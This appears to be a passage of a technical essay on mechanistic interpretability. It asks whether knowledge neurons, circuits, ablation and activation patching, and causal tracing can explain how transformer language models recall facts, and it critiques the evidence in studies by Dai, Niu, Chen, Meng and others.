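# From Knowledge Neurons to Circuits: Whether Neuron-Level Explanations Can Show How a Language Model Uses a Fact

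## How a transformer answers a factual question, and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained neural network. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of this research concerns simple facts. Given the words "The capital of Canada is", a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 or Meta's Llama continues with "Ottawa". Researchers can often identify a handful of neurons, small units inside the model, that raise the probability of that word. Some call these knowledge neurons.

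Even if a few neurons promote "Ottawa", identifying them may not explain how the model uses the fact. Some part of the network has to respond to Canada as the subject, and some part has to detect that the prompt is about a capital and not a currency. Both pieces of information have to reach the place where the model produces its next word. The model may also have to use the same fact to answer other questions, such as which river runs through Canada's capital. Promoting "Ottawa" is one step in this process, and probably a late one.

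### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt about Canada has five tokens, if each word counts as one, and each token has its own position. At every position the model holds a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers for that token, and each layer then adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

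A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Its MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. If Rₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and Mₗ is the output of that layer's MLP, the update is

Rₗ = Rₗ₋₁ + (sum of the layer's attention-head outputs) + Mₗ

After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream at the final position, here the word "is", to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

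"Canada" is the fourth token, and the model predicts the answer at the fifth. An MLP layer cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head has to carry information about Canada to the fifth position, and the same is true of "capital". A neuron that promotes "Ottawa" at the last position therefore depends on what attention heads have already moved there.

The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers. Leaving out a constant term, the output of an MLP layer for an input vector x is

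MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is the pattern that neuron i detects, f is a simple nonlinear function, and vᵢ is a fixed vector. The better x matches kᵢ, the more of vᵢ the neuron adds to the residual stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the top layer, for example, responded to text about television shows.

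The results for neurons' outputs were less clear. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's vector promoted most matched the next word of its top example for at most 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Neurons also rarely act alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

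Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector that a neuron in layer 5 adds is still part of the stream at layer 20, unless some component in between adds its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer gives "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later layer responds to the earlier one. A neuron in layer 5 may thus affect the answer directly, through a neuron in layer 12, or through an attention head that copies its contribution to another position. We can know that the neuron affects the answer without knowing which of these routes the effect takes.

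### The model as a graph

To track the routes, researchers represent the model as a directed graph. The nodes are the input embeddings, the attention heads, the MLP layers (or individual neurons) and the output. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is part of the second's input. Every component takes the whole sum so far as input, so almost every node has an edge to every node in later layers. For finer detail, researchers can count the same neuron or head at two token positions as two nodes.

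A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's nodes and edges that reproduces a chosen behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should answer "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit largely by hand, working backwards from the output, whereas later work often uses a program to search for the edges. The task needs no stored knowledge, since the answer is in the sentence. A circuit for a fact must also include the step where the model supplies a word that is not in the prompt.

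### Ablation and patching in a toy model

Researchers find and check circuits by intervening on the model while it runs. A made-up model with three parts shows how. Head H, at the final position, copies a signal from the country name and outputs 1 if the country is Canada and 0 otherwise. Neurons N and B sit in later layers at the same position, and each takes H's output as its value. When active, N adds 6 to the logit of "Ottawa" and B adds 2. The rest of the model gives "Ottawa" a logit of 2 for any country, because the word "capital" slightly raises the logit of every capital city. The logit is therefore 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 on the Canada prompt and 2 on "The capital of France is".

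Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, which is 0 in the toy model. On the Canada prompt, ablating N lowers the logit from 10 to 4, and ablating H lowers it to 2 because neither neuron then receives H's signal. In real models zero is an arbitrary choice, and later components may rely on a neuron's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its average over a set of similar sentences. This removes information that varies between the sentences, such as the name, but keeps information they share, such as the grammar.

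Activation patching is more selective because it takes the replacement value from a run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with the language. The choice of second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect, and it misses components that treat both prompts alike.

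Patching a value from the France run into the Canada run shows whether the original value is needed to produce the Canada answer. Patching in the other direction shows whether the Canada value is enough to restore that answer in the France run.

| Part patched | Canada run with France value (normally 10) | France run with Canada value (normally 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Head H | 2 | 10 |
| Neuron N | 4 | 8 |
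| Neuron B | 8 | 4 |

Patching N alone into the France run recovers 6 of the 8 points that separate the prompts. This result alone does not show that the fact is in N, because the patch directly sets the activation that H normally produces there. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring one late neuron restores the answer, even though that neuron normally depends on a head that the experiment does not identify.

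### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores summarise how well a proposed circuit C accounts for a behaviour. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, here the logit of "Ottawa". Write m(M) for its value in the full model, m(C) for its value with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(not C) for its value with the circuit itself ablated, and m(∅) for its value with every node ablated. Then, in the normalised form of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

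Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(not C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

The best faithfulness score is 1, and the best completeness score is 0 because none of the behaviour should remain once the circuit is removed. In the toy model, m(M) is 10 and m(∅) is 2, so the denominator is always 8.

| Proposed circuit | Logit, all else ablated | Faithfulness | Logit, circuit ablated | Completeness |
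|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| H and N | 8 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| H, N and B | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron N has a large effect under patching, but as a circuit on its own it has a faithfulness of 0, because nothing supplies its input. This score depends on what counts as a node. If the graph contains only neurons and the attention heads keep running in the background, N alone scores 0.75. A set of neurons can therefore score high even when much of the computation happens in attention heads that the analysis hasn't examined.

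The second row shows a weakness in the completeness score. The circuit of H and N leaves out B and still gets a perfect 0, since removing H also deactivates B. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives this as a reason not to rely on the measure, since it is easy to break a behaviour without having found all of its parts. Wang and colleagues used a stricter version, in which the circuit and the full model must stay similar when any part of the circuit is removed from both. This version reveals that B is missing, because removing N leaves the circuit with a logit of 2 and the full model with 4. Their own circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of the model's performance but did not fully pass the stricter test. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap between the circuit and the model almost as large as the whole effect.

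The scores also depend on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. Small changes often changed a published circuit's faithfulness score considerably, so I would not read much into a difference between 0.7 in one paper and 0.8 in another. Terms also vary between papers. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, use "completeness" for a circuit's ability to reproduce the behaviour by itself, which is faithfulness in the sense used above.

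### Doubts about neurons as units

All this assumes that a neuron is a sensible node in a graph. For some years many researchers thought it was not, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The students who examined Geva and colleagues' neurons found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features often occurred together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of its neighbours, but this causes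 little error if they seldom occur at once. In such a network no single unit corresponds to one feature, and a neuron labelled "the Ottawa neuron" may fit that label only on the prompts that someone tried.

Early comparisons seemed to support this. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activity as a few active units at a time. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour when they used features, but they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it when they used neurons.

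That result now looks like weak evidence about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that the earlier comparison used the outputs of the MLP layers, where the neurons' contributions have been mixed together. Using the hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring each unit's influence, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model.

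Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view from different evidence in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that neurons and autoencoder features scored in a similar range on a standard set of interpretability measures, but some of those measures discriminate poorly. On one that tests how well a few units predict a property of the text, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.876, autoencoder features 0.879, and a model with random weights 0.837. The agreement result is stronger evidence because it rests on interventions. Superposition is still a reason to check what else a neuron responds to, but it no longer justifies dismissing neurons in advance in favour of learned substitutes such as transcoder features.

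### Four tests of an explanation

An explanation of how a model uses a fact must do more than identify where an intervention changes the answer. Four tests help distinguish such an explanation from a list of those places.

The proposed parts are sufficient if they produce the answer when the rest of the model contributes nothing specific to the prompt. Faithfulness measures this for a circuit. A successful patch is weaker evidence because it inserts an already computed value without showing how the model computes it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that a successful patch also doesn't show that only the patched parts could produce the answer.

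If a circuit is necessary for an answer, removing its parts should remove the answer. This is harder to test in real models, because other parts can make up for the ones removed. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. A small effect from removing a component can therefore mean that the component is irrelevant or that it has a backup, and further experiments are needed to find out which.

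An explanation of how a model uses a fact should still hold when the sentence is reworded. If the neurons behind "The capital of Canada is" play no part in "Canada's seat of government is the city of", they explain a sentence more than a fact. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences built on different templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them, which is a reason to doubt that a circuit found with one wording will apply to another. However, the agreement circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) carried over to new words and to most changes of wording, though it failed when an adverb came before the verb. Agreement is a rule of grammar, and whether explanations of single facts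 carry over as well needs to be tested case by case.

The hardest test of an explanation is whether it predicts what happens when the model uses the fact in another task. This test is also the closest to what "using a fact" means. Wang and colleagues tried a version of it. Their circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated the original name did not have this effect. They admit that someone could have thought of the trick without the circuit. In the Canadian example, a researcher might alter the supposed Ottawa neurons so that the model answers "Toronto", then ask which river runs through Canada's capital. If those neurons hold the fact that the model draws on, the second answer should change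 too. Yao and colleagues cite the failure to use edited knowledge in this way as one reason to look beyond isolated neurons.

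## Knowledge neurons: explaining a fact by a few neurons

The idea that a few neurons hold a fact goes back to a similarity between the formulas for an MLP layer and a "neural memory", a network component that researchers proposed in 2015. A neural memory holds a list of keys, each paired with a value. It compares an input with every key, uses the softmax function to turn the matches into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. An MLP layer does almost the same, with each neuron's pattern kᵢ as a key and its vector vᵢ as the value, except that the weights need not add up to 1. Geva and colleagues therefore described MLP layers as key-value memories and studied what the memories contain.

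The patterns they found were mostly about language. In the lower nine of the 16 layers, most patterns concerned the form of the text, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as a range of times. They also selected the 100 neurons whose output vectors most strongly favoured a single token. For 46 of these, that token was the next word in at least one of the 50 pieces of text that activated the neuron most. One neuron completed a stock phrase by promoting "part", which came next in 92% of its top examples, including one that ended "owing in large".

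These results do not link any fact to a particular neuron. In most cases, no neuron's top token matched that of its whole layer. When one did, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Single layers also rarely determined the prediction on their own. When an MLP layer changed the model's top token, the new token was usually a compromise that differed from both the previous top token and the one the layer favoured.

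### Scoring neurons on a fill-in-the-blank prompt

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesised in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that MLP layers store facts as well as patterns, and that a small set of "knowledge neurons" expresses each fact. They studied BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a missing word using the words on both sides of the gap. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or about 37,000 neurons. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___", where BERT should fill the blank with "Dublin".

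The method gives each neuron a score for its contribution to the correct answer. Let w̄ be the neuron's normal value on the prompt, and let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets the neuron to w. The score is

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the derivative of P. The formula turns the neuron up gradually from 0 to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability responds along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. The technique, called integrated gradients, already existed as a way to score the inputs of a network.

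The toy model from the previous section shows why the derivative at the normal value would not be enough. Of the 10 in the logit of "Ottawa", neuron N contributes 6 and neuron B contributes 2. Suppose the only rival is "Toronto", with a logit of 5. The probability of "Ottawa" is then 0.993, which is so close to 1 that a slight change to N hardly affects it, and the derivative is only 0.04. Without N, however, the probability would be 0.269. The integral therefore gives N a score of 0.993 − 0.269 = 0.724. B's score is 0.041.

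Integrating a derivative gives the difference between the two endpoints, so the score as defined here is the drop in probability when a researcher ablates that one neuron. Like any single ablation, it therefore gives a low score to a neuron with a good backup. The score also depends on the shape of the probability curve, so B's score is about an eighteenth of N's even though B supplies a quarter of what the two neurons add to the logit. Neither neuron would be active without head H, but H gets no score because the method only examines MLP neurons.

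A high score on one prompt may also reflect the prompt's grammar or vocabulary. Dai and colleagues tried to filter out such neurons by comparing paraphrases:

1. They wrote each fact in several ways, using an average of 8.63 templates for each of 34 relations. This gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.
2. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score.
3. For each fact, they kept only the neurons that passed this test on more than 70% of its prompts.
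4. They raised or lowered the 70% in steps of five points until the facts of a relation had between two and five neurons on average.

The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Its last step guarantees a number in that range, so the average is not evidence of how compactly a model stores facts, although it is sometimes read that way. In the toy model, a 20% threshold would keep N and discard B.

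Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, probably in part because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank. In the early layers, little information about Ireland is likely to have reached that position. The search also excluded any neurons that recognise Ireland at the word "Ireland" itself, such as the "entity cells" of later research.

### The original evidence

Dai and colleagues tested the knowledge neurons they had identified by changing the neurons' values. Setting the values to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 29% takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. They compared these results with those for the same number of neurons chosen by how active they were. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their values lowered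 it by 1.27%. Neurons chosen by attribution score therefore affect the answer much more than neurons chosen by activity.

The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, and two facts with the same relation shared 1.23. On sentences that Dai and colleagues collected from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden), and 0.019 when it mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Dublin responded strongly to a sentence calling it "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and hardly at all to one that mentioned both Dublin and Ireland but only called Dublin a famed city. However, a neuron that detects talk of capitals in general would do the same, and the overlap between facts with the same relation suggests that some of the neurons work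 this way.

The researchers then tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the output vector of each of a fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and the old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5%. The same change to random neurons never made the new answer the top prediction.

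This is weaker evidence of storage than it seems. Adding a large multiple of the new answer's embedding to any active neuron's output vector makes that neuron promote the answer, whatever it did before. A random neuron is probably almost inactive on the prompt, so changing its output vector has little effect. Equally active neurons would have been a better comparison.

In another test, Dai and colleagues deleted the output vectors of the 20 neurons most often linked to a relation. For places of birth, this roughly doubled BERT's perplexity on that relation and raised it by only 1.1% on others. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the right word. It was 1,450 for places of birth before the deletion, so BERT was already poor at predicting these facts. Dai and colleagues presented the editing experiments as a proof of concept, and left open how the neurons interact and whether a model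 can use the stored facts in reasoning.

### The same method applied to grammar

Finding a few neurons for a fact means less if the method finds a few neurons for everything it is applied to. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", to search BERT for the neurons behind the correct choice.

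The procedure found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, a clean result by the field's usual standards. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. The singular neuron appeared in 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither appeared for words of the opposite number. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "several", "various" and "both", which were not used in the search.

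On three measures of how concentrated the scores were, the grammar rules and the facts fell in the same range, and their neurons were in the same upper layers. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model may handle both by the same mechanism. Neurons could still contribute to facts, because a network could use its neurons for both. But the similarity removes one reason for calling them knowledge neurons, since the procedure gives the same kind of result when the prompt contains everything the model needs.

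The neurons seem to respond to which words tend to occur together, which depends largely on grammatical agreement, rather than to the rule itself. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that occurs more often with plurals although English also allows "scattered rioting". "Single", "sole" and "unique" showed a similar bias towards the singular. Something similar could happen with a fact. "Ottawa" often occurs near "Canada" and "capital", and a neuron that responds to this pattern would look like one that stores the fact.

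The edits also seldom changed which word BERT preferred. In the main test, it preferred the correct word in 100% of the sentences before the intervention, and suppressing the neurons reduced this to 94.8%. In three related tests, the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 points.

This figure comes from a grammar test, where the noun is visible and the model has many cues, so it may understate the effect on facts. Niu and colleagues therefore cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and others that measured reliability, the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer. For knowledge-neuron edits to GPT-J, an open model that writes from left to right like GPT-2, reliability was 11.34% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and 1.66% on CounterFact, a set of false replacement facts. For T5-XL, a Google model, it was 22.51% and 47.86%. The method mostly failed outside the model it was designed on.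 Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use and that researchers should examine the whole circuit. They base this partly on symmetry and synonym tests of a different editing method, ROME.

### Why a shift in probability is weak evidence

Much of the evidence for knowledge neurons consists of changes in probability. A model's answer depends on which token is most probable, and the same token can stay most probable even after a large change. A 29% drop, the average that Dai and colleagues report, would lower an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.64. The model would still give that answer, because all the alternatives together have only 0.36. If the answer started at 0.40, the same drop would lower it to 0.28, and another answer might become more probable. We can't tell from an average over many facts how often that happens.

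A component can also contribute to an answer without containing the fact. Any component that pushes the residual stream slightly towards "Ottawa" will change that answer's probability. Removing B in the toy model lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.953, but nobody would say that B holds the fact. A set of neurons that holds the fact should also be necessary for the answer, unless the model has another copy of the fact.

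Measuring changes in probability can reveal small contributions that a count of changed answers would miss, which is why circuit researchers use similar graded measures. But the change also has to be specific to the fact. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared the change in a fact's probability with the change for a random fact of another type. Their score adds the ratio of these changes under suppression to the ratio under amplification. For English facts in a multilingual version of BERT, Dai and colleagues' method scored 3.944 and Chen, Cao and colleagues' refinement scored 4.035. On average, the target fact's probability changed only about twice as much as the unrelated fact's. The refinement did better on Chinese facts, scoring 10.285, which is a ratio of about five.

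### Several sets of neurons for one fact

To explain the small effects of suppression, defenders of the neuron view can point to a proposal Chen and colleagues made in the same work, that a model may hold a fact in several sets of neurons, any one of which is enough to produce the answer. They called these degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can do the same job. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 form one set and neurons 3, 4 and 5 form another, suppressing either set might have little effect, while suppressing both removes the answer. Each set may also contribute to other facts, so the sets are not just spares.

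Their definition has two conditions. Let P(all) be the probability of the answer when all of a fact's knowledge neurons are active. A group D is degenerate if

P(all) − P(all except S) ≤ T_low, for every proper subset S of D

P(all) − P(all except D) > T_high

where T_low and T_high are a low and a high threshold. Checking every possible group takes about 2ⁿ tests for n neurons, so they only checked pairs. They found such pairs in multilingual models and also in the English BERT and GPT-2, which rules out the explanation that a model simply keeps one copy of a fact per language.

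Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, removed the restriction to pairs. They grouped neurons by how strongly they were connected, selected the groups that stayed together over a wide range of distances, and then kept those that could produce the answer alone. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. Most of the drop came with the last group, as degeneracy predicts. In the same comparison, suppressing both neurons of a pair found by the older method lowered the probability by just 0.9%.

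The jump from 9% to 56% is the best evidence for degenerate neurons, but the softmax function can produce a similar jump without any redundancy. Suppose two neurons each add 5 to the logit of "Ottawa", which would otherwise be 1 point below its only rival. The probability of "Ottawa" is then 0.9999 with both neurons, 0.982 with one, and 0.269 with neither. Removing one neuron barely changes the probability and removing both lowers it sharply, even though their contributions to the logit simply add up. This can only happen when the model is nearly certain of its answer, and measuring the change in logits would show whether the softmax explains the results. Redundancy is still plausible, since Wang and colleagues found backup heads in their circuit for names.

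The answer also does not depend on these groups alone. With all of them suppressed, GPT-2 still assigned the correct word 44% of its original probability on average. Chen and colleagues note that a change in probability may not change the output, so they measured accuracy instead in one experiment.

Their grouping method also shows how hard it is to describe neurons in isolation. The distance between two neurons in adjacent layers is 1 divided by the strength of their connection. For neurons in layers further apart, it is the length of the shortest path through the fact's other neurons. The groups therefore extend across layers. But because the distance counts only steps between knowledge neurons, it leaves out direct effects through the residual stream and every route through an attention head.

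### When two rankings choose different neurons

Redundancy could also explain why different methods identify different neurons. Some methods suppress a neuron to test how much the model depends on it, while others measure its activity to estimate how much information it carries. If several neurons carry the same signal, suppressing the most informative one may not do the most damage.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (October 2026) provide a recent comparison in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, though they did not study MLP neurons or stored facts. They gave five models from the Qwen and Gemma families a record with a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two, so the models only had to copy the answer from the prompt. They first found between one and nine attention heads per model that mattered for this task. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the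 output vector of such a head.

They ranked these neurons in two ways. For the causal ranking, they set each neuron to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. For the correlational ranking, they measured how well each neuron's activity distinguished prompts about network records from ordinary prompts. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models, Qwen3.5-4B. In three models, the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads.

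Even the neuron that both rankings agreed on did not reliably indicate retrieval on new data. Kadir and colleagues trained simple detectors to recognise from a neuron's activity whether the model was retrieving a network record, and scored them by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detector for that neuron fell from 1.000 on the original kind of data to 0.535 on records from another source. In three of the other models, the single-neuron detector did worse than chance on the new records. Detectors that used the full output of the selected heads scored at least 0.971 in all five models.

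This is only indirect evidence about knowledge neurons. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which is some reason to treat it as a natural unit. In a standard attention head, one could mix the output numbers and adjust the weights to compensate without changing what the model does, so there is little reason to expect one number to carry a whole signal. But the warning about method applies to both. Dai and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on a set of templates and then checked their activity on new text. Whether two such measures agree should be tested in each model, and a neuron that passes on one set of prompts may fail on another.

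### Different neurons for different wordings

Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter assumes that all wordings of a fact use the same neurons, and treats any others as noise. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption, in work presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They found the neurons for each wording separately in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave every fact a consistency score:

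CS = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

If three wordings give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {5, 6}, only one of the six neurons, neuron 2, occurs more than once, so the score is 1/6. This measure is lenient because a neuron counts as shared even if it appears for only two of many wordings.

The consistency scores were low. With a fixed cutoff, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3 counted as inconsistent under all three localisation methods. These percentages depend on the cutoff, so the scores are more informative. Inconsistent facts in Llama 3 averaged 0.03. Even the consistent ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so more than 80% of their neurons were found for only one wording. The original filter may therefore have removed most of the neurons the method found, treating them as noise.

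Some of the variation could come from errors in the scoring, so Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by setting the weights of their neurons to zero. They measured how often this worked on the wording used to find the neurons, how often it worked on other wordings, and how well unrelated answers survived. The results for Llama 3 were:

| Type of fact | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated answers | Rise in perplexity |
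|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those with steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons found with one wording hardly affected the model's answers to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons found with every wording did affect them, but it also damaged much else in the model. Even on the original wording, erasure worked in only about a third of cases, so the neurons were usually not necessary for the answer.

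Chen and colleagues conclude that, for such facts, the neurons depend on the query rather than the fact, which they call query localisation. The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. For that row, they chose neurons that had a high average score over all the wordings and varied little between them. Erasing these neurons worked on other wordings about as well as it did for consistent facts. So the inconsistent facts do seem to have some neurons that are shared across wordings. These neurons may contribute moderately to every wording but fall below the threshold on each one, as B does in the toy model.

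The second part of query localisation is the claim that attention selects which neurons express the fact. Chen and colleagues infer this from an experiment in which they suppressed attention to "knowledge synapses", the positions that received the most attention in each head. The neurons for the current wording became much less active, and the probability of the answer fell. The neurons for other wordings and a random set of neurons changed little.

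The experiment shows that the neurons depend on attention, but the claim that attention selects among them needs more evidence, because the neurons for other wordings were hardly active to begin with and had little activity to lose. An intervention on attention would be evidence of selection if it turned off one wording's neurons and turned on another's while the model still answered "Ottawa". Without that evidence, the simpler explanation is that the neurons respond to whatever information the attention heads pass to them, which differs between wordings.

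On either reading, query localisation implies that a set of neurons needs an account of what happens in other layers. If the active neurons depend on the wording and on attention, listing them describes a late result of a computation that began elsewhere. Chen and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They defend neurons as the most natural unit of study and present their proposal as an improvement to the neuron view. Neurons may well be good nodes for a circuit, as the results of Arora and colleagues suggest, but that does not make a set of them a complete explanation.

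Replacing neurons with a different unit would not remove the difficulty. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues for using features from sparse autoencoders instead, because neurons are polysemantic. But a feature at the last position depends on earlier attention heads just as a neuron does, and researchers would still have to explain how two wordings that activate different neurons lead to the same city.

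## From "Beats Music" to "Apple": the stages of factual recall

From 2022 onwards, researchers studying left-to-right language models traced what happens before neurons at the end of a prompt promote the answer. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", their account is roughly as follows. MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the residual stream at the last token of its name. Attention heads carry the relation, ownership, to the final position. Heads in later layers then extract "Apple" from the information about Beats Music. The order of these stages has held up well in newer models, but it is less clear which components carry out each stage, and the account does not identify the neurons involved.

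### Restoring one state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
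2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so the model will probably not answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but reset the residual stream at one position and one layer to its clean value. The rest of the model continues from there.

If P is the probability of the correct answer, then

Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

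Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Repeating the third step for every position and layer shows where clean information about the subject helps recover the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. They called this the early site. They also found a late site at the final token in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from that position. Restoring MLP outputs at the early site recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the late site.

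A further experiment tested whether the early site depends on the MLP layers' computation. The researchers restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the state at the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring it at higher layers still worked. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to have to process the clean subject before it can help produce the answer.

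Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention in the upper layers then copies these facts to the final token. They tested this by rewriting facts in a single MLP layer with an editing method called ROME. However, causal tracing alone can't show how the model reads the relation, because the noise affects only the subject and the words for the relation are the same in every run.

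### Blocking attention to the subject or the relation

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed both parts of the question. (Mor Geva also led the 2020 study of MLP layers as key-value memories.) They used the fact that only attention can move information between positions. The output of an attention head at the final position is a weighted sum over the positions it can read:

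Head output = Σⱼ αⱼ W xⱼ

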